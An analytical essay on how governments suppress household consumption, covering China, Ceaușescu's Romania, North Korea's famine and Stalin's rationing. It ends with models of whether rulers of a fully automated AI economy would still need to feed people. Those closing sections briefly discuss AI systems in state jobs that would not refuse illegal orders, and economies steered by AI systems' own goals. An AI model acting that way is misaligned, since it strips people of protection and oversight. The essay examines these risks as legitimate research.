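Chinese developers sell many flats before building them, and when their finances collapsed after 2021, they left millions of buyers waiting. By the end of 2025, a government lending programme had helped developers deliver about 7.5 million homes. The World Bank estimates that this was 15–40% of the homes sold but unfinished, which leaves at least 11 million undelivered. The buyers still waiting gave up years of consumption to pay for homes they can't live in. The IMF estimates that finishing the homes sold by troubled developers would cost the government about 5% of GDP.

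Other investment has paid off better. The IMF credits state-led investment with technological advances and larger shares of world markets. Like South Korea's exporters before them, Chinese makers of batteries and electric cars have to satisfy foreign customers. But subsidies help them do it, and when a foreign buyer pays less for a car than it cost to make, Chinese households are subsidizing that buyer.

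### Falling investment and rising exports

Housing investment fell from 12.3% of GDP in 2020 to 6.1% in 2025. Total investment fell by only 3.5 points of GDP, because firms and governments invested more in other things. Foreign buyers made up for much of the lost demand. The trade surplus reached $1.2 trillion in 2025 (Wain-Williams 2026, *Boosting consumption*), and rising net exports provided almost a third of that year's growth.

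In 2026 the fall in investment spread beyond housing. Fixed-asset investment in the first ten months was 8.1% lower than a year earlier, and 5.1% lower excluding property, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *国家统计局：10月份国民经济运行总体平稳、向新向优* (2026). Exports rose by 17.6%, but imports rose faster, so the surplus in goods grew by only about 4%. The bureau acknowledged that the country still had strong supply and weak demand. Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026) quotes the bureau's spokesman, who attributed the fall in investment mainly to a new stage of development and industrial restructuring.

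Household spending did not make up for weak investment. Real household income per person rose by 4.4% in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as fast as GDP, which grew by 4.6% according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). But retail sales of goods and services rose by only 2.5% in the first ten months, before adjusting for inflation. In the first quarter, real household consumption grew by 2.6% while GDP grew by 5.0%, so consumption's share of GDP was probably falling again. The weak investment and retail sales figures are hard to reconcile with such fast GDP growth, partly because the monthly investment figures include land purchases, which GDP leaves out, and retail figures miss some household spending on services.

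Exports let China produce more than its own people buy, but they depend on foreign demand. In early 2026 many of the foreign buyers were firms. High-tech exports grew by almost 31% in the first five months of the year, helped by worldwide spending on AI equipment, while exports of clothing and furniture were weak. Exports also depend on other governments, which can impose tariffs to protect their own factories. American tariffs on Chinese goods rose by about 23 percentage points during 2025, although Chinese exporters made up for most of the lost sales elsewhere, particularly in South-East Asia.

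The government has tried to raise consumption by subsidizing trade-ins of old cars and appliances. It provided 150 billion yuan for trade-ins and equipment upgrades in 2024 and 300 billion in 2025, about 0.2% of GDP. The IMF expects the scheme mainly to bring purchases forward. A family that replaces its refrigerator in 2025 won't need another in 2026. The government cut back the subsidies in 2026, and retail sales of goods rose by just 0.9% in ten months.

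In July 2026 the government published its first five-year plan devoted to consumption, promising higher minimum wages, better social security and more public spending on health, education and care for the elderly. The plan's main target is to raise annual retail sales of consumer goods from just over 50 trillion yuan in 2025 to about 60 trillion in 2030. This is modest, because it requires growth of less than 4% a year before adjusting for inflation. If GDP grows as the IMF forecasts, these sales would fall from about 36% of GDP to 33%. Household consumption could still rise as a share of GDP, but only if spending on services, which retail sales mostly exclude, grows much faster.

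### Why leaders hesitate

Chinese officials told the IMF that social spending should rise only as the economy and public finances allow, and that better jobs and incomes would raise consumption more. They have some reason to be cautious about spending, because public debt was about 127% of GDP in 2025 by the IMF's broad measure, which includes borrowing by local governments' investment companies.

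The consultancy Trivium China (2026) says the Communist Party is deeply averse to borrowing for welfare. China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned in 2021 against welfare programmes that support lazy people. Trivium also reports that leaders think households would spend more on services if there were more services worth buying. So in 2025 they chose to invest in services, which raises consumption only if people decide to spend.

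Leaders also want to decide what the economy makes, and they want China to produce its own advanced chips and other technology. The government can direct cheap credit to a chip factory, but if it adds the same money to village pensions, old people will decide whether to spend it on pork, a doctor or a grandchild's school fees.

Cost alone can't explain why the government hesitates to raise social spending. The IMF estimates that doubling social spending in the more rural regions would cost about 1% of GDP a year, a quarter of what it thinks the government spends on supporting favoured industries. The government could pay for this by subsidising fewer firms instead of borrowing more. Officials told the IMF that they would cut some local subsidies but keep supporting new priority industries.

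## What happened in Romania and North Korea, where living standards collapsed?

In Romania in the 1980s and North Korea in the 1990s, governments held down household consumption without achieving lasting growth. Romania used the resources it saved to repay foreign creditors. North Korea's economy was shrinking, and its government gave the army priority over what was left. Romania's regime fell in 1989, while North Korea's survived a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

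### Romania's loans

Nicolae Ceaușescu, who led Romania from 1965, wanted to industrialise quickly. In the 1970s his government borrowed abroad to buy machinery for steelworks, chemical plants and oil refineries. *The strange case of Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu* (Georgescu, 2023) reports that many projects planned for two or three years took seven to ten, so some loans fell due before the factories had made anything to sell.

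The refineries did particular damage. Romania doubled its refining capacity while its own oil output was falling, so it had to import crude. Its oil bill rose from about $500 million in 1975 to $3.8 billion in 1980, partly because of the price shock that followed the Iranian revolution. At times it sold refined products abroad for less than the crude had cost because it needed the foreign currency.

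Interest rates rose at the same time. Romania owed about two-thirds of its debt to commercial banks at floating rates, so an increase of 10 percentage points would have added roughly $650 million a year to its interest payments. In 1981 it fell behind on its payments. Banks, already nervous about Poland, cut off new credit.

### Why Ceaușescu repaid everything

From 1982 Romania's creditors agreed to spread out its payments, and governments charged an average of only 3.5% interest on the loans they rescheduled. Poland and Hungary made similar deals and stayed in debt. But in December 1982 Ceaușescu's party resolved to halve Romania's debt by the end of 1985 and clear it within another two or three years. Casangiu (2026), in *Food and Politics*, dates Ceaușescu's decision to the end of 1981.

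The IMF and the World Bank wanted Romania to restructure the industries that used the most energy, which Ceaușescu regarded as interference. The political scientist Ban, in *Sovereign Debt, Austerity, and Regime Change*, argues that Ceaușescu repaid Romania's loans early to keep control of policy. Georgescu calls the decision irrational. Hurrying to repay loans at 3.5% interest was poor economics, but it made more sense for a ruler who thought his creditors would make him give up his industrial plans.

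The table gives Georgescu's figures for the debt, and the yearly payments of interest and principal from IndexMundi's *Romania*, which reproduces World Bank data.

| Year | Foreign debt, $ billion | Payments to creditors, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| 1981 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| 1982 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| 1983 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| 1984 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| 1985 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| 1986 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 1987 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
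| 1988 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 1989 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

To earn the money, Romania had to sell more abroad than it bought. It pushed exports of fuel, steel, fertiliser, grain and meat, often at a loss. But according to GATT's *Romania*, a table from the world trade body of the time, the value of exports in 1982–86 was never more than about 2% above its 1981 level, though volumes may have risen if prices fell. The surplus came from lower imports, which fell by a fifth in 1982 alone.

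Romanian factories ran short of raw materials and spare parts. In 1986 the government planned to take nearly a third of the country's tractors out of service and breed 90,000 more horses, according to Country Studies' *Romania Agriculture*.

Stalin's grain exports paid for new machines, while Romania was paying for machines it already had, some of them nearly useless. The steelworks at Călărași cost about $2 billion, and its liquidation after 1990 recovered about 1% of that. In Feldman's model, households give up consumption so that the country can build more capacity, but in Romania existing capacity deteriorated even as households consumed less.

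### Food, heating and light

In 1981 the Romanian government rationed food for the first time since 1953. A decree that October made it a crime to buy more than a month's supply of staples such as oil, sugar and flour, punishable by six months to five years in prison. The historian Mioara Anton explains in RRI's *The culture of shortages* that people could not shop outside the place where they lived. Each county was supposed to feed itself, but state agencies collected nearly all the produce and returned less than they had taken.

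In 1985 Romania's official allowance per person was about 55 kg of meat and fish a year, 114 eggs, 20 kg of fruit and just under 10 kg of cooking oil. That comes to about a kilogram of meat and fish and two eggs a week. Most people could not get this much. Nobody knows how much they actually ate, because the country stopped publishing food consumption figures.

Ceaușescu said Romanians ate too much. An official nutrition programme aimed to cut the average diet from 3,300 calories a day to between 2,800 and 3,000. In 1988 he put the average at 3,200, which he still considered too high.

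Farmers had to deliver fixed amounts of food to the state before feeding their own families, including 800 litres of milk per cow. They could sell any surplus at markets, where food often cost five times what the state paid. A 1983 law capped market prices at 5% above those in state shops, which gave farmers less reason to sell openly.

In 1982 the government raised energy prices by 20% and cut the amounts that homes and firms could use. Gas, electricity and heating failed repeatedly during the following winters, and officials cut street lighting.

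Death rates suggest serious hardship but no famine. Nolte, Scholz and McKee (2004), in *Progress in health care, progress in health?*, calculated how many years a newborn could expect to live before age 75.

| Expected years before age 75 | 1980 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian men | 63.7 | 63.5 |
| Hungarian men | 63.3 | 63.5 |
| West German men | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| Romanian women | 67.5 | 67.6 |
| Hungarian women | 68.1 | 68.7 |
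| West German women | 70.1 | 71.2 |

Fewer Romanian babies died, but more adults died of heart disease. Over the period, life expectancy for both sexes fared about half a year worse than in Hungary. That gap is a rough estimate of austerity's effect, since Hungary had a similar system and milder shortages. Comparing Romania with West Germany would overstate the effect.

Romania also had the highest maternal death rate in Europe in 1989, but the main cause was different. Ceaușescu had banned most abortions, and unsafe abortions caused 87% of maternal deaths, according to *Induced Abortion as a Family Planning Strategy in Romania*.

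### Brașov and the fall of the regime

On 15 November 1987, the day of local elections, workers at a lorry factory in Brașov marched into the city centre to protest against pay cuts. Workers from other factories and townspeople joined them, and the crowd grew to perhaps 20,000. They broke into the party headquarters and burned portraits of Ceaușescu. Security forces cleared the streets, and courts banished dozens of workers to other towns.

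The government did not change course. In 1988 it paid foreign creditors $4.1 billion, more than in any other year. Unlike the Polish strikers of 1980, the Brașov workers had no chance to organise across the country.

Romania made its last debt payment in March 1989, but rationing continued. In December, a crowd in Timișoara tried to stop officials from evicting a Hungarian pastor, and the protest turned against the regime. Troops fired on demonstrators, and the unrest reached Bucharest. On 22 December the army changed sides and Ceaușescu fled. Soldiers shot him and his wife three days later. Estimates of the number of people killed that month range from about 700 to 1,300, and most of the deaths came after he fled.

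Austerity can't explain the timing of the Romanian government's fall, because it had already lasted eight years. The communist governments of East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where people ate much better, had lost power a few weeks earlier. *Political economy and the ghosts of the past* (Ban and Tamames, 2015) attributes the fall to a combination of the debt crisis, austerity and changes in Soviet policy. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union had stopped using its army to rescue allied governments.

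Many Romanians came to believe that officials had staged a coup behind the protests. Former party insiders did take power, but Ban and Tamames think the size and spontaneity of the protests make "revolution" the better word. Austerity probably helps explain why so few people defended Ceaușescu. He had also concentrated power in his family, so the party had no reformers in office who could negotiate a peaceful exit.

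### How North Korea's food system failed

North Korea's public distribution system provided grain to most people who did not live on collective farms, roughly two-thirds of the population. Farms delivered their crop to the state, which sold rations at very low prices, usually twice a month. The size of a ration depended on age and occupation, so a miner received more than an office worker. Farmers received their share once a year, after the harvest. Private trade in grain was illegal, so a family whose ration did not arrive had few lawful ways to replace it.

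North Korean farming depended on fertiliser and electric irrigation pumps, which depended on imported fuel. The Soviet Union had supplied much of this on easy terms, but from 1991 it demanded payment in hard currency. By 1993 imports from Russia were about a tenth of their late-1980s level. China made up part of the loss, then cut its grain exports in 1994. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimates that the North's economy shrank every year from 1990 to 1998, by about 30% in total.

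The North Korean government cut rations in 1987, and in 1991 it ran a campaign telling people to eat two meals a day. By 1994 food deliveries to parts of the industrial north-east had largely stopped. Severe floods in the summer of 1995 destroyed crops and grain stores and filled coal mines with water. They made the famine much worse but did not start it. They also gave the government a reason to ask for foreign aid without admitting that its food system had failed.

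Officials then cut farmers' yearly grain allowance from 167 kg per person to 107 kg. Farmers hid grain and picked crops early, as Soviet peasants had done when the state took too much, and less grain reached the towns.

Kim Jong Il, who succeeded his father in 1994, made "military first" the state's guiding policy. The armed forces had about a million members in a population of some 22 million. They had their own supply system and took grain directly from farms. This protected the army as an institution, though many conscripts still went hungry.

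### Counting the dead

Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 220,000, the government's figure, to 3.5 million. The highest estimate came from Good Friends, a South Korean Buddhist charity that asked refugees in China how many of their relatives had died and applied the results to the whole country. But most refugees came from the north-east, where hunger was worst, and people from badly affected families were more likely to leave.

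Demographers can avoid this problem by comparing North Korea's censuses of 1993 and 2008. Suppose the first counts 100,000 women aged 40–44, and death rates from before the famine imply that 96,000 of them should still be alive fifteen years later. If the second counts 93,000 women aged 55–59, about 3,000 died who would otherwise have lived. Adding up these differences across all age groups gives the number of excess deaths. Children who were born and died between the censuses appear in neither, so demographers estimate their deaths separately.

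Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek used the censuses to estimate 240,000 to 420,000 excess deaths between 1993 and 2000. Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West had earlier estimated 600,000 to 1 million, but Goodkind's later work using the 2008 census suggested roughly half a million. The lower estimates have better evidence, but they rely on censuses run by the government responsible for the famine. They also depend on assumptions about how far death rates would have fallen in normal times.

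### Could the government have imported more food?

The American scholars Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland argue that the North Korean government could have prevented most of the famine deaths. When foreign aid arrived, the government bought less grain abroad, so the aid partly replaced its own purchases. Haggard and Noland estimate that covering the shortfall would have cost $100–200 million a year. In 1999 the government bought about 40 fighter aircraft from Kazakhstan while still reducing its grain purchases.

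One objection is that even this sum was hard to find. North Korea's recorded exports were worth less than $1 billion a year in the mid-1990s, so the grain would have taken at least a tenth of its export earnings and perhaps a quarter. It had defaulted on Western loans years before and could not easily borrow. It also had to import fuel and fertiliser, and cutting those imports would have reduced the next harvest. The fighters are good evidence of the government's priorities, but the government bought them after the worst of the famine, so they don't show what it could afford in 1996.

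Imported grain might also have gone to the army and the capital, but that would count against the government, since it controlled the distribution. Haggard and Noland's case seems strong overall. An army of a million was expensive, and a government that cared more about the hungry could have cut other imports first.

### Why one regime survived

Both governments punished dissent severely, but North Korea's punished whole families and sent many people to prison camps for life. It also isolated its people much more. Romanians could listen to Radio Free Europe, and in 1989 they heard one communist government after another lose power. North Korean radios received only state stations, people needed permits to travel, and communist rule in neighbouring China had survived the protests of 1989.

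The two countries' armies also behaved differently. Ceaușescu had favoured his secret police and used soldiers as cheap labour on farms and building sites. When the crowds grew in December 1989, the army abandoned him. Kim gave his generals status, supplies and businesses to run, so they had much more to lose if he fell. His army also never faced crowds like those in Bucharest. North Korea's hungriest people were scattered through the north-east, far from the capital, and spent their time looking for food.

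Outside help also mattered. Ceaușescu sent money abroad throughout the 1980s and received no outside help. North Korea received food from China, South Korea, the United States and others. Haggard and Noland estimate that aid at times fed about a third of the population. The aid saved lives and let the government spend its own foreign currency on other things.

Many other North Koreans survived through trade the state had forbidden. They sold furniture, gathered wild plants, cooked snacks for sale and smuggled goods from China. Women did much of the trading because officials watched men's attendance at work more closely. Markets brought food to towns the ration system no longer supplied, although people with nothing to sell could still starve where food was on sale. Officials took bribes and let the trade continue.

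These markets probably helped the regime survive, since people who could feed themselves had less reason to revolt. They also made people less dependent on the state. In 2009 the government tried to regain control by replacing the currency, at one new won for 100 old ones, and limiting how much cash each household could exchange. This wiped out many traders' savings. Prices soared, people complained openly, and within months the government let the markets reopen.

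### North Korea in 2026

North Korea sells weapons to Russia, a large new customer, and has sent about 15,000 combat troops to support Russia's war in Ukraine. In return it receives money, food and energy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025*.

The Bank of Korea estimates that North Korea's economy grew by 3.1% in 2023, 3.7% in 2024 and 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). The bank relies on intelligence and trade data because the country publishes no official statistics. Part of this growth was a recovery. Output had fallen for three years from 2020, according to NewsTomato's *지난해 북한 경제 3.5% 성장…1인당 국민소득 187.3만원* (2026), and has only recently passed its level of 2017, when the United Nations tightened sanctions.

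The North Korean state has gained. By a rough calculation from their share of output, mining and manufacturing contributed about 1.5 percentage points of the 3.5% growth in 2025, partly through arms production for Russia. The Bank of Korea also thinks foreign-currency income from the troops rose sharply, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

Households have probably gained something as well. Farm output rose by 3.6% in 2025, helped by good weather, and light industry grew. The government is trying to build modern hospitals in 20 cities and counties a year. But the estimates count shells sold to Russia as output and don't show how much households consume. Whether the shell sales make families better off depends on how much of the proceeds the government spends on their food, fuel or medicine.

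Average income in North Korea is still about $1,300 a year, one twenty-eighth of South Korea's. Since the pandemic, the government has also tried to move grain sales from the markets to state shops, so families who live by trading may have lost income while the economy grew.

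## Why did past rulers have to keep people fed, and would an AI economy?

The rulers in all these cases needed peasants to grow food, workers to run factories, and soldiers to protect the government from foreign armies and its own citizens. They could not push household consumption below a certain level, the consumption floor, without losing output, soldiers or power. The floor did not keep everyone alive, because rulers needed some people much more than others.

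### Pay and effort under Stalin

Output usually falls long before workers starve. Gregory and Harrison (2004), in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, use this idea to explain how Stalin's government decided how much to invest. In their model, the state tries to maximize the gap between what workers produce and what they consume. Workers make a full effort if they think their wage is fair. Below that wage, they turn up late or drunk, slow down or stay away, and at a still lower wage they strike or rebel. The table gives an invented example.

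| Consumption offered to workers | Output | Left for the state |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 40 | 95 | 55 |
| 30 | 75 | 45 |
| 20 | 0 (general strike) | 0 |

A ruler who wants to have the most left to invest offers 40. Offering 10 more reduces that amount by 5, while offering 10 less reduces it by 10 and brings him closer to a revolt. So even a ruler who cares nothing for workers has a reason to risk offering too much rather than too little.

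Stalin seems to have understood this. He called the "provisioning of workers" one of the most contested issues before the Politburo, the party's top committee. When productivity fell in a city, he took it as a sign of poor supplies and ordered consumer goods sent there. The Politburo also cut its investment budget in 1933 and 1937. Officials attributed the cuts to inflation and rising construction costs, while Gregory and Harrison think the leaders feared provoking the workers. The two explanations overlap, since inflation reduced what wages could buy.

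The state also tried to force people to do more work. A law of June 1940 made it a crime to miss twenty minutes of work. Between 1940 and 1952, courts issued 15 million convictions for absence or quitting without permission, in a country with 31 million public employees in 1940. Workers and managers responded by covering for one another. In eight industrial ministries in 1947, only about 16% of recorded desertion cases led to a conviction. Courts also convicted many diligent workers for trivial offences, so working hard gave people little protection.

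The labour camps tested how far force could replace reward, because the state controlled what prisoners ate. Camp managers cut the rations of prisoners who missed their work quotas, then found that hunger made them too weak to meet the quotas. Guarding prisoners was also expensive, with one guard for every ten in 1950. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that, according to camp managers' figures, prisoners produced 50–60% less than free workers, though they also had fewer machines and worse conditions. The camps increasingly paid wages in their last years. Within three months of Stalin's death in 1953, his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, released 1.5 million prisoners, 60% of the total. Because Beria was not known for compassion, Gregory and Harrison take the release as evidence that the camps had failed economically.

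### The most useful people ate first

Stalin personally wrote the rules of the rationing system that lasted until 1935. The rules set rations by category and occupation, on the principle "He who does not work on industrialization shall not eat". During the famine of 1932–33, areas of Ukraine with industries the government favoured had lower excess mortality, according to a study cited by Zhuravskaya and colleagues.

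A second peacetime famine killed between 1 million and 1.5 million people in 1946–47. The harvest had failed, but the country still had enough food to keep everyone alive. Ellman, whose work Gregory and Harrison summarise, concluded that the state in effect chose who would die by denying them food. The camps also got rid of prisoners who could no longer work. By one estimate, at least 800,000 prisoners died shortly after the camps released them on medical grounds between 1930 and 1955.

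Weber, Castaneda Dower and Markevich, in *The Value of a Statistical Life in a Dictatorship*, estimate how much an ordinary citizen's life was worth to Stalin. They study the Great Terror of 1937–38, when the police picked many victims more or less at random from social and ethnic groups the regime distrusted. Killing these people slightly improved Stalin's chances of staying in power, because some of them might have been disloyal, but the economy lost their work. The economists use regional differences in the number of victims to infer how much output Stalin would give up for greater security.

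They put the value of one random citizen's life at $43,151, about 6% of the American estimate for the 1940s. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report about $85,000, in 2019 prices, from another version of the study. Both figures are valid only if Stalin weighed losses against gains consistently. The comparison with America is loose, because American estimates measure what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death, while the Soviet figure measures what a ruler would give up to spare someone else.

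The Soviet figure comes from a model in which a ruler who kills people loses what they would have produced. If a machine in an AI economy could do a person's work just as well, such a ruler would have no economic reason to spare that person.

### Soldiers and crowds

A government also needs armed people who will obey it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers can't do too much harm to the population their soldiers and police come from, because these forces may refuse orders, overthrow the government or let others overthrow it. Romania's army turned against Ceaușescu in 1989.

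Fear can replace loyalty for a time. Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe research on Soviet soldiers in the Second World War. Those from areas with more political repression before the war were less likely to flee and more likely to fight to the death, but they won fewer medals for bravery. Another study found that Ukrainian districts hit harder by the famine of 1932–33 were more loyal to Moscow while it could credibly punish them. Under German occupation and in the last Soviet years, these districts were more hostile to Moscow than others were.

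Workers can threaten rulers by stopping production, as Polish strikers did when they forced the government to withdraw price rises. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that Western European elites accepted democracy and the welfare state partly because they feared revolution. Riots endangered them personally, and strikes stopped their factories.

Automation would end the threat of strikes, but unemployed people could still storm a palace, and whether they succeeded would depend on who or what was guarding it. Carvalho cites research showing that Chinese local governments respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that the purchases reduce unrest. These systems still need police officers to make the arrests, but a government with reliable armed robots would not need officers for that.

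### When food is an input

In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann published a model of growth that treats workers' food much like fuel for machines. Workers consume what they need in order to work, and everything else goes into expanding production. As *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains, later theories look for the growth path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. Von Neumann's model instead finds the highest constant rate at which the economy can grow:

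output of each good ≥ (1 + growth rate) × input of each good

Suppose an economy produces a single good and has capital of 100, which yields 25 a year after replacing whatever wears out. Workers need 10 of this to live, which leaves 15 to add to capital, so the economy grows by 15% a year. The workforce has to grow just as fast, and Soviet growth ran into trouble when the workforce could not keep up with capital.

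A ruler who wants only growth will give workers no more than 10, but giving them less may slow growth. If a ration of 8 makes them so weak that they produce only 22, only 14 is left for investment, and growth falls to 14%. The consumption floor in this economy is therefore 10.

Now suppose machines replace all the workers at a running cost of 5. The economy can grow by 20% a year, and a shortage of workers won't slow it down. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes a similar process, in which the economy invests its output in more AI systems that do people's work. Under some assumptions, growth exceeds 30% a year even without further technological progress.

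The people still need 10, but feeding them no longer helps produce anything. If the ruler feeds them anyway, only 10 is left to invest in the first year, and growth is 10% instead of 20%.

The size of this burden depends on whether people receive a fixed amount or a share of output. The table compares three policies after 20 years.

| What people receive | Capital | People's yearly consumption | Share of output |
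|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,834 | 0 | 0% |
| A fixed 10 a year | 1,967 | 10 | 2% |
| 40% of output | 673 | 67 | 40% |

A fixed allotment of 10 takes 40% of output at first but only about 2% after 20 years. By then the economy could easily support everyone, and whether it did would depend only on the willingness of those in control.

However, the fixed allotment leaves the economy about half as large as it would otherwise have been, because everything people ate in the first years could have gone into growth. A ruler with no rivals might not mind this, since it amounts to a delay of less than four years, but one in an arms race might think it too dangerous to have an economy half the size of an enemy's.

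The ruler could give up less growth by delaying the allotment. If it began after ten years, the economy in year 20 would be only 7% smaller than with no allotment. But people can't go ten years without food. Feldman's planners were similarly tempted to postpone consumption, except that they had to keep their workers alive in the meantime.

The example also assumes that food doesn't become harder to provide. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI firms could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If the cost of the allotment rose as fast as output, it would still take 40% of output after 20 years. Even if its cost didn't rise, people would still live on the same 10 in an economy almost twenty times as large.

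### The argument that AI removes the floor

Kulveit and colleagues argue that past societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they relied on people to keep them running. The record supports a weaker claim. Stalin's government survived two peacetime famines and North Korea's survived one, so a government can let many people starve if it keeps feeding the ones it needs most. This makes the warning about AI more serious, because these governments let millions die even though they still needed workers and soldiers, and a government that needed neither would have even less reason to feed people.

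They also argue that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be similar. This could happen without a tyrant, because firms and governments that kept relying on people would lose out to rivals that did not, and people might give up their influence one convenient step at a time.

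In a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that economists associate with oil. Rulers who get their money from oil have little reason to build schools, and Drago and Laine fear that whoever controls advanced AI will have little reason to invest in people. They favour AI tools that make people more productive, so that those in power still need people.

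Oil states also show that this outcome isn't inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Qatar's monarchy doesn't tax its citizens' wages, yet it gives them free health care and well-paid public jobs. In Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, most people have remained poor despite the country's oil. All three governments still need people to staff their armies and offices, so their examples don't show what would happen if machines did those jobs too.

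Carvalho describes an extreme case that he regards as a tail risk. A family that owns a car factory now has to hire workers and sell cars to pay for its food, cooks and gardeners. With advanced robots, it could use the factory to make machines that grow its food and clean its house. Carvalho calls such self-sufficient estates "palace households". Their owners wouldn't need anyone else, unlike a feudal lord, who had to protect his peasants because he depended on them for food.

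GDP might even fall in this scenario. When a robot cooks for its owner, nothing is sold, so the work would not appear in GDP and the government would have no sale to tax. Complete self-sufficiency seems unlikely, since even a very rich family would find it easier to buy computer chips than to make them. But owners could trade with each other and still ignore everyone else.

### Would the economy run out of customers?

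The old argument about Ford's robots suggests that the owners of an AI economy would have to keep people rich enough to buy things. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas works out when this would be true. He imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the work, so the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 items a day, though its machines could produce 10,000.

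In a numerical version, workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners only 20%. If labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, output drops by 48%, even though the economy can produce more than before.

This happens because the owners save money that nobody invests. When Imas allows for investment, he finds that it would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output from falling. He considers this unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear. However, Singapore came close to that level in the 1980s, and a state that wants more power stations, chips or weapons can order them. Owners may also find new things to buy, such as life-extending treatments. Imas thinks AI is unlikely to shrink the economy, though he stresses that people could be much worse off even if it grows.

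Mao, in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, goes further and argues that human consumption is not essential to an economy. He thinks people have been indispensable because their ideas and skills spread productivity gains from one industry to another. If AI could do this too, companies could prosper by selling mainly to each other. The companies would still need goals, but these could come from their owners' desire for power or from the AI systems themselves.

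Some owners would still want customers. In a model from *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025), people buy necessities first and move on to luxuries as their incomes rise. Mass production is profitable only if enough people can afford the product. When AI replaces skilled workers, the middle class disappears and luxury makers lose their buyers. These firms may therefore support limits on AI use or a basic income funded by a tax on profits. Firms that sell necessities have customers even when people are poor, so they prefer low taxes.

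If the firms in Saint-Paul's model compete by lobbying, the makers of necessities win, because they sell to more people and can pay more for influence. If lobbying also decides the tax rate, they get a rate of zero. Henry Ford's interest in well-paid customers is therefore a weak safeguard even in a model where firms depend on mass markets. It would be weaker still if firms could also sell to governments and each other, which the model leaves out.

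### An economy that has to serve buyers

McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, proposes giving a fully automated economy the explicit goal of maximising the goods it provides to people, weighted by the prices they pay. Each purchase would work like a vote on what to produce.

He builds on the work of Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet economist who in 1939 developed a mathematical method for planning production. Suppose people pay 100 for a car whose parts, apart from the engine, cost 70. Nobody buys engines on their own, but the engine is worth 30 because of what it adds to the car. Kantorovich called such values "objectively determined valuations". With the right valuations, every factory used in the best plan breaks even, and no idle factory could make a profit. A central computer or competing AI firms could therefore arrive at the same result.

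With this goal, machines have value only if they eventually help make something people buy, so Tugan-Baranovsky's coal-and-iron economy would score zero. Soviet leaders had Kantorovich's mathematics but pursued other goals.

The proposal works only if people have money, because someone with none has no votes. McAllester notes that rich people would have more say than poor people, and suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. His mathematics describes a single moment, so it doesn't determine how much to invest now for later consumption. Whoever controls the economy would also have to choose this goal and stick to it.

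### Other reasons to feed people

People could also keep an income by owning part of the economy. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models households that save and build up capital. As machines take over production, their labour becomes almost worthless, but their consumption grows without limit because their savings keep their value. Most people own too little capital today to live on it, so Imas suggests a public fund that would give everyone a stake. Alaska already has one, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. But ownership protects people only while someone enforces it. The Soviet state, for example, took horses and grain that peasants owned.

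Votes can protect people who do no work. Poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, entirely because of higher public pensions, according to research that Carvalho cites. Retired people were no longer useful as workers, but they could vote. This is good evidence that a democracy will support people it doesn't need economically, but weaker evidence about a society in which nobody's work is needed, because working people paid for those pensions and expected to receive pensions themselves.

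Laws and constitutions could guarantee everyone an income, but judges, officials and police have to apply them. Today these people can refuse an illegal order. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems doing the same jobs would not refuse, or that laws would become too complex for people to understand and challenge. They also point out that a public income gives the government power over everyone who depends on it.

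Those in control may keep people fed because they care about them. In the 1990s, South Korea and the United States sent food to hungry North Koreans whose work and votes they did not need. They may also have had diplomatic motives, but the aid still fed people. Feeding people would also take a smaller share of income as the economy grew. But rich countries now give well under 1% of their income in foreign aid, so people may not be willing to give strangers the 2% in the example.

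### AI investment and American growth today

Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to US growth in early 2026, about a third of the 2.1% total.

Estimates like this depend heavily on how economists treat imports. Suppose an American company spends $100 billion on data centres, including $60 billion on foreign chips and servers. After subtracting the imports, the spending adds only $40 billion to American GDP. Trade statistics show how many computers the country imports but not how many end up in data centres, so economists must estimate how much to subtract.

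Even a perfect correction would not show how much the economy would have grown without AI. The electricians who wire data centres might otherwise have built homes or offices. But the figure also leaves out any extra output from people and firms that use AI.

The data-centre boom could reduce household consumption's share of GDP, as any investment boom can, but that alone doesn't mean it suppresses consumption. Companies are building data centres because they expect to sell AI services to people and other firms. Investors provide the money voluntarily, and no law stops households from spending their wages. If customers don't want the services, the companies will lose money and stop building, a risk that Soviet steelworks did not face.

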